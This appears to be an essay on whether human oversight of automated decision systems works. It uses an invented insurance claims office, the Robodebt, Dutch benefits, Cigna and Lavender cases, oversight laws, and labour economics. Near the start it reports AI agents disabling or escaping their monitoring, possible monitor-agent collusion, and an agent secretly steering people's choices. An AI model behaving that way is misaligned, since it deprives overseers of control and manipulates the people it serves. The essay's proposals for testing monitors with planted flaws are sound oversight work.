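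A second AI system could read all 1,000 decisions. Suppose it flags 80% of the errors and 5% of the sound decisions. It would raise 65 flags an hour, 16 of them correct. The overseers have time to review 50, and would catch about 8.6 of the hour's 20 errors, or 43%, which is far better than they could do alone. Now suppose the second system makes many of the same mistakes as the agents and flags only 30% of the errors. The overseers would catch about 3.8 errors an hour, hardly more than with the simpler rule for picking cases, but they would notice little difference because the system would still raise 55 flags an hour.

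AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they review. Pistillo and colleagues add that the monitor and the agent might collude, or that the agent might escape monitoring altogether. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring. A company that relies on AI review also lets software determine which problems people hear about, which is close to level 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

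The best safeguard is to test the monitors and the people together. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both. American airport security already inserts images of fictitious weapons into screeners' X-ray scans, and clinical laboratories have to analyze samples whose correct results the testers already know. Apollo has a professional interest in the idea because it has run such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors. Neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Such a test may overstate how well reviewers normally perform, since those who suspect a test behave differently.

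Requiring approval only for acts that are hard to undo would reserve human time for decisions where a mistake does the most harm. The insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim later, but it cannot restore a damaged car that an agent has sent to the scrapyard. If 30 decisions an hour were hard to undo, reviewing them properly would take 180 of the overseers' 300 minutes and leave time to review 20 other claims. Fewer requests might also reduce approval fatigue.

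The insurer gives up any check on thousands of smaller mistakes, which it will correct only if customers complain. Someone must also decide in advance which acts are irreversible, and a family that spends the winter in a hotel because its fire claim was wrongly refused may think such refusals belong on the list. A formal right of approval does not guarantee an independent decision either. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure does not measure the agent's influence exactly, but it is high enough to make planted tests worthwhile here as well.

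The last option is to limit how much the agents do. If the insurer wanted a six-minute review of every decision, its five overseers could keep up with only two of the 40 agents, which would defeat the purpose of buying them. A milder rule would tie the agents' pace to the queue of flagged claims. With 65 claims flagged an hour and time to review 50, the queue grows by 15 an hour, and 120 customers are waiting by the end of an eight-hour day. Slowing the agents to about 770 decisions an hour would let the overseers review every flagged claim the same day.

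The insurer would then settle 230 fewer claims an hour than its agents could. A rival that let its queue grow, or stopped sending flagged claims to people, would be faster and cheaper. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, this kind of competition will weaken oversight over time. A regulator could remove the first insurer's disadvantage by holding both companies to the same limit on unreviewed flags, but it would also have to stop them from meeting the limit by making their monitors flag fewer claims.

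## Do institutions let the overseer say no?

An overseer with enough time and skill to find a wrong decision may still be unable to change it. Suppose one of the five overseers in the claims office spends six minutes on a refused claim and sees that the customer missed the deadline because he was in hospital. If the insurer's rules make no exception for illness, she lacks the authority to pay him. If an override means 20 minutes of paperwork, she lacks the time. If her manager marks down overseers who hold up the agents, she lacks protection. Any one of these could leave the refusal in place.

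The overseer may also be able to decide a single case without being able to change the rule behind it. She overturns the agents' refusal to pay one patient's claim, and an hour later they refuse another patient's claim for the same reason.

Four cases show how institutions can leave people without the power to say no. The evidence is uneven. A royal commission and a parliamentary committee investigated the first two cases. The other two rest on internal company records and the accounts of former staff and anonymous officers, and the institutions concerned dispute them.

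### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian programme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes how the programme changed income checks in the overview of its report, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reprints at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Where the two differed most, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year.

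Under Robodebt, the department planned to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was too high. But Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without income would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight of the year. The system could then raise a debt for the months when she was entitled to the benefit.

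To prove the system wrong, she might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. The department also left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

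The department had reason to expect errors. Its analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount an officer calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Also in 2014, lawyers at another department had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

At first, nobody could override the online system in individual cases. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them. Staff elsewhere in the programme could see what was wrong. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, who wrote in early 2016 that "we are being asked to ignore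 evidence that no debt exists". She told her supervisor, a help desk and two directors, and a year later she wrote to the head of the department. The commission found that the department head had failed to engage with her concerns. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017. According to Johnson (2023), other frontline staff would give evidence to the commission only anonymously because they feared repercussions.

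Saying no would have cost the department money it had already promised. *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (The New Daily, 2022) reports that a senior manager told the commission that colleagues resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more reviews. The commission concluded that the focus on savings meant it was "never an option to stop".

In 2017 the minister required a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt. Averaging remained, so the person doing that step was applying the same unlawful method. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, investigated that year and found that the system complied with the law, after officials gave it a false account of the earlier legal advice. The scheme continued until after the government's Solicitor-General advised against aspects of averaging in September 2019.

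The government agreed in 2020 to pay A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation, according to The New Daily (2024). The public service commissioner later found that the department's former head had breached the code of conduct 12 times, including by responding insufficiently to whistleblowers. SBS reports that her successor and ten unnamed officials also breached the code. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two, one for misleading officials in 2015 and the other for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four. The commission referred nobody for prosecution, partly because courts could not hear key admissions made during its investigation. It took years, but blame reached senior people, the opposite of what happens in Elish's moral crumple zone.

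### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had qualified. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the reviewers received no information about why an application had scored highly. An official might therefore open a file knowing only that it had a high risk score. Most people would probably look harder for a mistake in such a file and find one.

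The consequences came from the authority's reading of the law, which held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs were entitled to nothing. A missing receipt for €100 could therefore lead to a demand to repay a year's benefit of €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. An official who thought the demand was out of proportion had little legal room to reduce it. The authority also investigated whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency of fraud, and those investigations did not depend on the model.

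Warnings from inside the tax authority also failed. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer there, advised that the authority had treated one such group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice.

A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had all failed these parents. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state began paying compensation. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal case against officials.

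### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to compare the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code. If the pair is not on an approved list, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors for denial. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The invented overseers have 18 seconds per decision, 15 times the average for Cigna's doctors.

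According to former employees, the doctors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. One doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. Another former doctor told ProPublica that the claims didn't even include the patient's sex. Each doctor received a monthly scorecard of the cases she had cleared.

If a doctor had opened each file in this system, the review might well have cost Cigna more than the claim. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process because a nurse and then a doctor looked at it, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected the change to add about 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and it added the test.

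Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test was meant to check for a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

Cigna rejects this account. It says PxDx is a simple matching tool without algorithms or AI, covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically. According to the company, patients have already had their treatment, their doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and most patients face no extra cost. It adds that savings go to its clients and that Cigna's doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

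Even if much of this is true, it does not answer the main criticism. A high approval rate does not measure how carefully doctors read the other 6%. Cigna says its medical directors review claims where the codes do not match, but Alan Muney, the executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews those claims. Patients sued, and Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the original report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

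### Lavender

The public evidence is weakest for the case with the highest stakes, a system called Lavender. It comes from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war, which the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. A manual check of several hundred names had found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly.

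These officers said commanders then let them treat the list almost as an order, without having to examine the underlying intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers also described constant pressure from above to produce more targets. People had set the limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. The officers put the limit at 15 to 20 for a junior militant in the war's early weeks.

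The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources, and says its rules require analysts to examine every target independently and check that it is lawful.

Both sides agree that the system exists and that people reviewed its output, but they disagree about what it produced and what the review involved. No outside body has published the records that could settle this. A formal duty to examine each target can still allow a 20-second check if nobody measures how long people take. The officers do not describe anyone being held responsible for a wrong identification.

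### Software faults and human rules

One way to find the source of a failure is to ask whether people following the same rules by hand would have made the same mistake.

| Case | Faults in the software | Rules and targets that people set |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | It sometimes deleted income people had declared, or counted it twice when an employer's name did not match | Averaging, the burden of proof on recipients, and savings targets |
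| Dutch benefits | The model gave no reasons for its scores | Nationality as a risk factor, and full repayment for small errors |
| Cigna | None that the reports identify | Approved pairs of codes, denials without opening the file, and monthly scorecards |
| Lavender (as reported) | About one identification in ten was wrong | A 20-second check, pressure for targets, and limits on civilian deaths |

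Robodebt can be compared with a version the department ran in 2015, before the online system was ready. Staff did the processing in that version, but it also relied on averaging, and the rule was wrong whoever applied it. Most of the damage in the other cases also seems to come from what the right-hand column lists.

The software still contributed to the harm, because it let the people who set the rule reach far more of the public with fewer staff in between. Officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, and in September 2016 the automated system began sending out 20,000 notices a week. No department could have applied a bad rule that fast with people alone, and more of those people might have objected. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

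### What the law requires of the human

Lawmakers have mostly responded to such cases by requiring human involvement. Some laws require a person to be present, some require that person to be able to disagree, and some require proof that the person makes a difference.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* objects that a company can escape the rule by setting up a human review department. European data protection authorities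 have tried to prevent this with guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay loans and sold the scores to banks. It argued that the banks made the decisions, but the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The test is therefore how much the machine influences the outcome, even when a person formally decides. By the same reasoning, a fraud score in the claims office could count as the decision if overseers nearly always followed it.

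The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, but the Act leaves "meaningful" largely to be defined by later regulations and guidance. It also permits automated decisions in more circumstances than before, as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

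The EU's AI Act is more specific about the overseer. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. They probably would not apply to the claims office, because the Act's list of high-risk insurance uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and this insurer settles home and car claims.

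Khan shows that American states have taken different approaches. A 2025 Virginia law requires some "human involvement" in critical criminal-justice decisions. A 2026 Washington law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Texas prohibits using algorithms to deny such benefits. Khan also warns of bills that would remove the duty to disclose AI use in a healthcare document if a human has reviewed it, however cursory the review.

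In September 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. A bill on the subject, SB 947, required more than a person's signature. As Khan described it that August, the bill let employers use algorithmic recommendations only to assist with decisions such as hiring, firing and promotion, and it required reviewers to compile their own evidence about the worker, which would be hard to do in 1.2 seconds.

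| Law | What it asks of the human | Presence, capability or effect |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Involvement in the decision | Presence in the text, capability in the guidance |
| SCHUFA judgment | A decision that does not draw strongly on the score | Looks at the machine's influence, but not at whether review improves anything |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement | Capability, loosely defined |
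| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understanding, competence and power to override | Capability |
| Virginia, 2025 | Some involvement | Presence |
| Washington, 2026 | Review by a physician | Presence of a qualified person |
| California, 2026 | A firing decision not made by AI alone | Presence at least; independent evidence, as in SB 947, would add capability |

None of these laws requires an institution to prove that its overseers catch errors or change outcomes. Cigna's case shows why such proof matters. Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds, and a qualified doctor signed every Cigna denial.

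Protection for the overseer is also rare. A California bill in Khan's survey, AB 2575, would shield healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. Another, SB 1011, would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override a model. An earlier version of SB 1011 also banned performance metrics that push workers to accept the model's recommendations. That ban was no longer in the bill by August, although such pressure seems to have been important in at least three of the four cases.

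### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys about 40 such policies and argues that the whole approach is mistaken. He finds that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. A policy can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable without making it any safer, because the government can answer every worry about the system by pointing to the person who checks it. Agencies and vendors can then pass responsibility for the system to its overseers.

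Under his alternative, before an agency used an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For the claims office, the equivalent would be to test five overseers on a few thousand old claims, and publish how many errors they caught, before the first agent went live.

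Governments have not yet taken this advice. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current American plans for AI in government.

Robodebt both supports Green's proposal and exposes a weakness in it. Australia's cabinet approved the scheme in advance, but it relied on a submission that did not mention averaging and falsely said the department would not change how it assessed income. Prior approval works only if the people who approve can see the evidence, so Green's plan depends heavily on its requirement for evidence and public review. If the department had been required to publish its 2014 comparison, in which 95% of averaged debts differed from the manual figure, the scheme would have been very hard to defend.

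### Human review as a matter of dignity

Some people defend human review without claiming that it makes decisions more accurate. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish several roles for a person in an automated process. Besides correcting errors, the person can give reasons for a decision, take responsibility for it, or protect the dignity of the person it affects. On this view, a woman who has lost her home in a fire is owed a conversation with someone who can understand what that loss means, even if the agent's calculation was correct.

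This argument supports appeals better than mass approval, because an overseer who clicks past a customer's claim never speaks to her. It also depends on the person she reaches having the power to help. If an employee can only read the agent's reasons aloud, being heard may feel worse to her than getting a letter. The argument is compatible with Green's view, since an institution could drop the routine approvals, justify the system in advance and spend its staff time on people who object.

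In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein is sceptical of such general defences. He argues that the law creates three different overseers: a final decision-maker, a system operator and a supply-chain input. Each arrangement helps an organisation manage efficiency, compliance and liability. Cigna's doctors would seem to be final decision-makers on paper, and their signatures met a legal requirement whether or not they helped patients.

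### Measures an auditor could check

Most of these systems already keep records that make an overseer's authority easier to measure. We could learn a good deal about whether an overseer can say no from four kinds of data.

An auditor can start by measuring how often overseers override agents, but a low rate can mean that the agents are good or that the overseers are powerless. The auditor should also count how many overrides managers reverse. If overseers try to change 40 decisions in 1,000 and managers reverse 30 of those changes, the managers hold the authority.

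The logs record the time spent on each case, but averages can hide cases signed in batches. A better measure is the share of refusals that someone signed without opening the file. Cigna used scorecards to track its doctors' output, which suggests that collecting such numbers costs an insurer very little. A regulator could have used the same figures as a warning.

Penalties for overriding are harder to find. With only five overseers, comparing the bonuses of those who override often and those who rarely do would reveal little, because chance differences would be too large. The auditor would do better to read the targets, count the extra steps an override requires and interview staff in confidence. She could also measure the time between staff reporting a fault and the rule changing in response. For Robodebt, the change came about three and a half years after Taylor's first warnings.

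Appeals show whether wrong decisions get corrected, but their success rate alone can mislead. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 5% of customers appeal and 80% of them win. That corrects 40 refusals. If the 950 customers who did not appeal had equally good cases, another 760 refusals were wrong. If only people with strong cases appealed, almost none of the other refusals may have been wrong. ProPublica reports that US lawmakers raised this problem in a letter to Cigna, noting that about 80% of one group of the company's denials, for treatments that needed approval in advance, were overturned on appeal, and asking whether the rate for PxDx was similar. An auditor can estimate how many unappealed refusals were wrong by having someone re-examine a random sample of them.

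Outsiders can see almost none of this today. Saeri and colleagues point out that the AI Act's disclosure duties cover only notices to individuals and technical files for regulators, so companies need not report publicly on the AI risks they face. They also cite evidence that disclosure can change behaviour. After the UK made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. But the quality of a review is easier to disguise than emissions, and a company that had to publish its time per case could tell staff to leave files open longer.

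The Robodebt commission recommended that Australia consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies make their business rules available to independent experts. The Ombudsman had cleared the scheme after relying on what officials told it, so the new body would need access to raw logs and frontline staff as well as the agency's own account.

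## Does human work stay essential?

Rules and records can protect an overseer who says no, and so can the insurer's need for her work. If claims processing stops whenever she stops working, her manager has a reason to listen to her regardless of the rules. Whether people keep this power depends on what work remains for them as machines improve, and economists disagree about what that will be.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

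Most of the debate starts from the task model of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. As Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, automation displaces people from the tasks that machines take over. It can also lower costs, which may raise demand for the product and so for the people who do the remaining tasks. Innovation can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, an effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

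All three effects could occur in the claims office. The agents displaced the handlers, cheaper claims handling might let the insurer cut premiums and sell more policies, and supervising agents is a new task. In the model, the gains don't necessarily make up for the losses.

It also matters which tasks the machine takes. Gans describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on this. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the exceptions and the clients' questions remain. Fewer people can do the remaining work, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part of a job instead, more people can do the rest, and employment may rise while wages fall.

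Forecasters often count how many of a job's tasks AI could help with and call the result the job's exposure. Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that these figures measure what AI can assist with and do not predict job losses. Adding up exposed tasks also assumes that automating one task leaves the value of the others unchanged, which Imas considers almost certainly wrong for most jobs.

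### Why the remaining tasks gain value

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, a product's value depends on the quality of each step multiplied together. If a worker does each of ten steps at 99% of perfect quality, the product is worth about 90% of a perfect one. At 95%, it is worth about 60%.

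In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply this idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one of her tasks, she can spend more time on the others and do them better, so automation can make her more valuable.

In a simple version of the argument, only speed matters. Suppose a claims handler's job consists of ten six-minute tasks, all of them required for every claim. A machine does any task it takes over instantly and as well as she did.

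| Tasks automated | Handler's time per claim | Claims settled per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 8 | 12 minutes | 5 |
| 9 | 6 minutes | 10 |
| 10 | None | As many as the machine can settle, with or without her |

If a worker's job consists of ten tasks that take equal time and machines take over nine of them, she can spend all her time on the tenth and produce ten times as much. Once machines take over the tenth task too, she no longer adds anything to output.

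Gans and Goldfarb's model is about quality. Suppose a worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours she spends on it. If a machine does *k* of the tasks at quality θ and she divides her time equally among the rest, output is

θᵏ × (*ah* / (*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If a handler has ten tasks, the first machine needs to be only 39% as good as she was at the task it takes over for output to rise, because she uses the time it frees to improve the other nine. The standard rises as more tasks are automated. When she has two tasks left, a machine has to do one of them 2.5 times as well as she originally did, and for the last task it has to be ten times as good. This is a reason the last human tasks may be hard to automate, but the numbers depend on quality rising in proportion to the time spent on a task. A handler with an hour to look at a photograph probably won't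 judge it ten times better than she did in six minutes.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes a similar argument about the whole economy. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such steps weak links and argues that growth will not speed up much until machines do the vast majority of them. For example, if software makes up 2% of the economy, even unlimited free software might make the economy only about 2% richer, since everything else would be as scarce as before.

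Much of the dispute between economists and AI developers is over how long weak links will last. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The economy gains each time a task moves from people to machines, but the tasks people still do are weak links that hold it back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that economists who reason this way expect output to be about 4% higher by 2040, while AI researchers and chief executives expect large effects within decades or even years.

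Telephone companies had a weak link that lasted for a very long time. Feigenbaum and Gross studied the American company AT&T, where operators who connected calls by hand once made up more than half the workforce. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. The company did eventually replace the operators, but their work was tied to nearly everything else it did, so it had to reorganise itself around the machines first.

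Some jobs may also include work that is missing from any list of tasks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), observes that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically while their numbers have grown, although he knows of no specific task at which they still beat it. One explanation, suggested in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, is that organisations also allocate authority and settle conflicts, and a machine that helps with this does not necessarily replace the people who do it.

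Even if each worker becomes more valuable, there may be fewer of them. When a product gets cheaper, employment grows only if customers buy enough more of it. In car insurance, for example, making claims cheaper to settle does not lead to more crashes. If an insurer's 50 claims handlers each become ten times as productive and the number of claims stays the same, it needs only five of them.

### Why rising value gives no warning

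Suppose a settled claim is worth £30 to the insurer. A handler who settles ten an hour with the machines' help contributes up to £300 an hour. Then a machine learns the tenth task and can do her share for £10 an hour. Her work now saves the insurer only the £10 an hour it would otherwise spend on the machine.

Her value was high because no machine could do the tenth task, and it would have been just as high if such a machine had been 20 years away. She therefore could not have judged from her output or pay how close the machine was, and both may peak just before it arrives.

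Employers also have more reason to automate a job's last task than its earlier ones. Imas imagines a company that could spend $10 million to automate one task. If 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, the company keeps paying the worker, but if this is the only task left, it saves her whole wage. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that jobs like these could become steadily more valuable and then suddenly disappear, because no company invests in automating the last task until all the others are automated.

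For the same reason, Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants. Consultants have high exposure scores, but they do seven or eight tasks that depend on one another, while long-haul drivers mostly do one.

Other warnings are still possible. For example, the insurer could run agents on the tenth task alongside the handler and count how often the agents get it right, but it would see those results long before she did.

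### Restrepo's case that people will not be missed

Restrepo helped develop the task model, but his account of the long run is much less reassuring. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. He belongs to Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the chapter is theoretical and doesn't use the company's data.

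He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* must expand for output to keep growing, or its price will rise without limit. His possible examples include energy production, science, logistics and decision making. *Supplementary work* is valuable, but output can keep growing without more of it. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples, though he says the boundary will depend on what people want in future.

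The argument assumes that AGI arrives and that computing power then grows without limit. If only people can do some bottleneck work, the amount of it stays fixed because the number of people is limited. As everything else expands, each additional unit of this work becomes more valuable, until it is worth more than the computing power needed to produce it and someone automates it. The same happens to every other bottleneck. Restrepo therefore accepts that the last human tasks become very valuable, but argues that this value leads to their automation.

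People and computers then contribute to output separately instead of multiplying each other's work. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work,

*Y* = *A* (*Q* + *H*),

where *Y* is output, *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replicate everything people do, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. A worker earns *A* times the computing power needed to replace her. If an hour of an overseer's work would take 20 units and each unit is worth £2, she earns £40 an hour, because employing her frees 20 units for other uses.

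However much computing power the economy adds, that wage does not rise. Suppose replicating everyone's work would take 100 units and *A* is 1:

| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Labour's share of income shrinks toward zero even though nobody's pay falls, because nearly all the growth goes to whoever owns the computers. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to automate their jobs, since otherwise someone would automate those too.

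Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as people did before, they would earn what such a group earned then. If the economy is already efficient, moving them there cannot raise output, so their labor must be worth at least as much where they are. The argument covers only total wages, and some workers could still lose a great deal.

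How they lose depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If companies have plenty of computing power and are waiting for better algorithms, as in the ten-task handler's case, a worker's pay drops suddenly when a machine learns the last task that needs her skill.

The outcome may be very far off. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains at the lower figure come to 8 × 10²⁵, so computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold just to match them. But the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and a machine may not need to imitate a whole brain to do a job such as settling insurance claims.

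### What economists dispute

In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept much of the paper's framework but doubt several of its assumptions. They argue that no amount of computing could replace an athlete, because people watch sport for the human struggle. They concede that this may not matter for growth, since machines could sustain growth without being able to do every job, and this concession strengthens Restrepo's main conclusion.

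Thompson and colleagues' objection about workers is more damaging. Restrepo compares a world without AI automation to a fully automated one, but people in 2026 live somewhere in between. Workers whose skills are still scarce may be earning a premium that they would lose under full automation. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that wages would keep matching what workers contribute if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

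Other scarce resources could invalidate the result. If growth depends on rare minerals, for instance, doubling both labour and computing power will not double output. Restrepo agrees that his argument about wages fails if workers and machines compete for such resources, though he expects AGI to help expand their supply.

Computing power may not keep growing as he assumes. Thompson and colleagues show that microprocessor prices, adjusted for quality, fell 48% a year in 1994–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013. These figures are old, and the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues think the same physical limits apply to those chips. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A machine's ability to do a job is therefore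 a poor guide to when an employer will buy it.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the premise that computers can do all work. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, human labor will always be a bottleneck. If the task can be automated but takes a great deal of computing power, human labor remains a bottleneck only while computing power is limited. Physical jobs such as repairing an old roof are hard for machines today, but it is difficult to show that any of them will stay impossible to automate.

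*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies directly to Restrepo's title, arguing that people will be missed because human verification is the bottleneck. As machines produce more, someone has to decide what they should do, check the results and accept liability for them. This would give the five overseers a secure future. But the need for checking protects their jobs only if people check better than machines do. In the experiments with planted errors, people missed many of the errors and often worsened the results of a machine that was better than they were. Accepting liability is a safer role because a law can reserve it for people, although a quick signature may satisfy that law.

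People may also want to keep some decisions for themselves on principle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* says "moral limits" apply to tasks where people believe a human being should exercise moral judgement, and that these limits may weaken as AI improves. Sentencing a defendant seems a much stronger candidate for such a limit than refusing an insurance claim for a cracked windscreen.

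### What the labour market shows so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025.

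Payroll records are recent and detailed enough to show a change in one age group that would not show up in national averages. But the 19% is a relative figure, so it does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. The same gap would appear if employment had grown by 23% in less-exposed occupations and stayed flat in the exposed ones.

The records also cannot prove that AI caused the gap. Critics objected as soon as the first version came out, although it had controlled for other economic shocks (Fortune, 2026). SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That supports the pattern, but ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so any decline that began earlier that year probably had another cause.

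Danish data show much less change, though they are older. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to monthly government records up to December 2024. They compared changes in earnings and hours between people and workplaces that adopted chatbots and those that did not, and ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. According to *Large language models small labor market effects*, a summary of the research, this also held for intensive users and early-career jobs.

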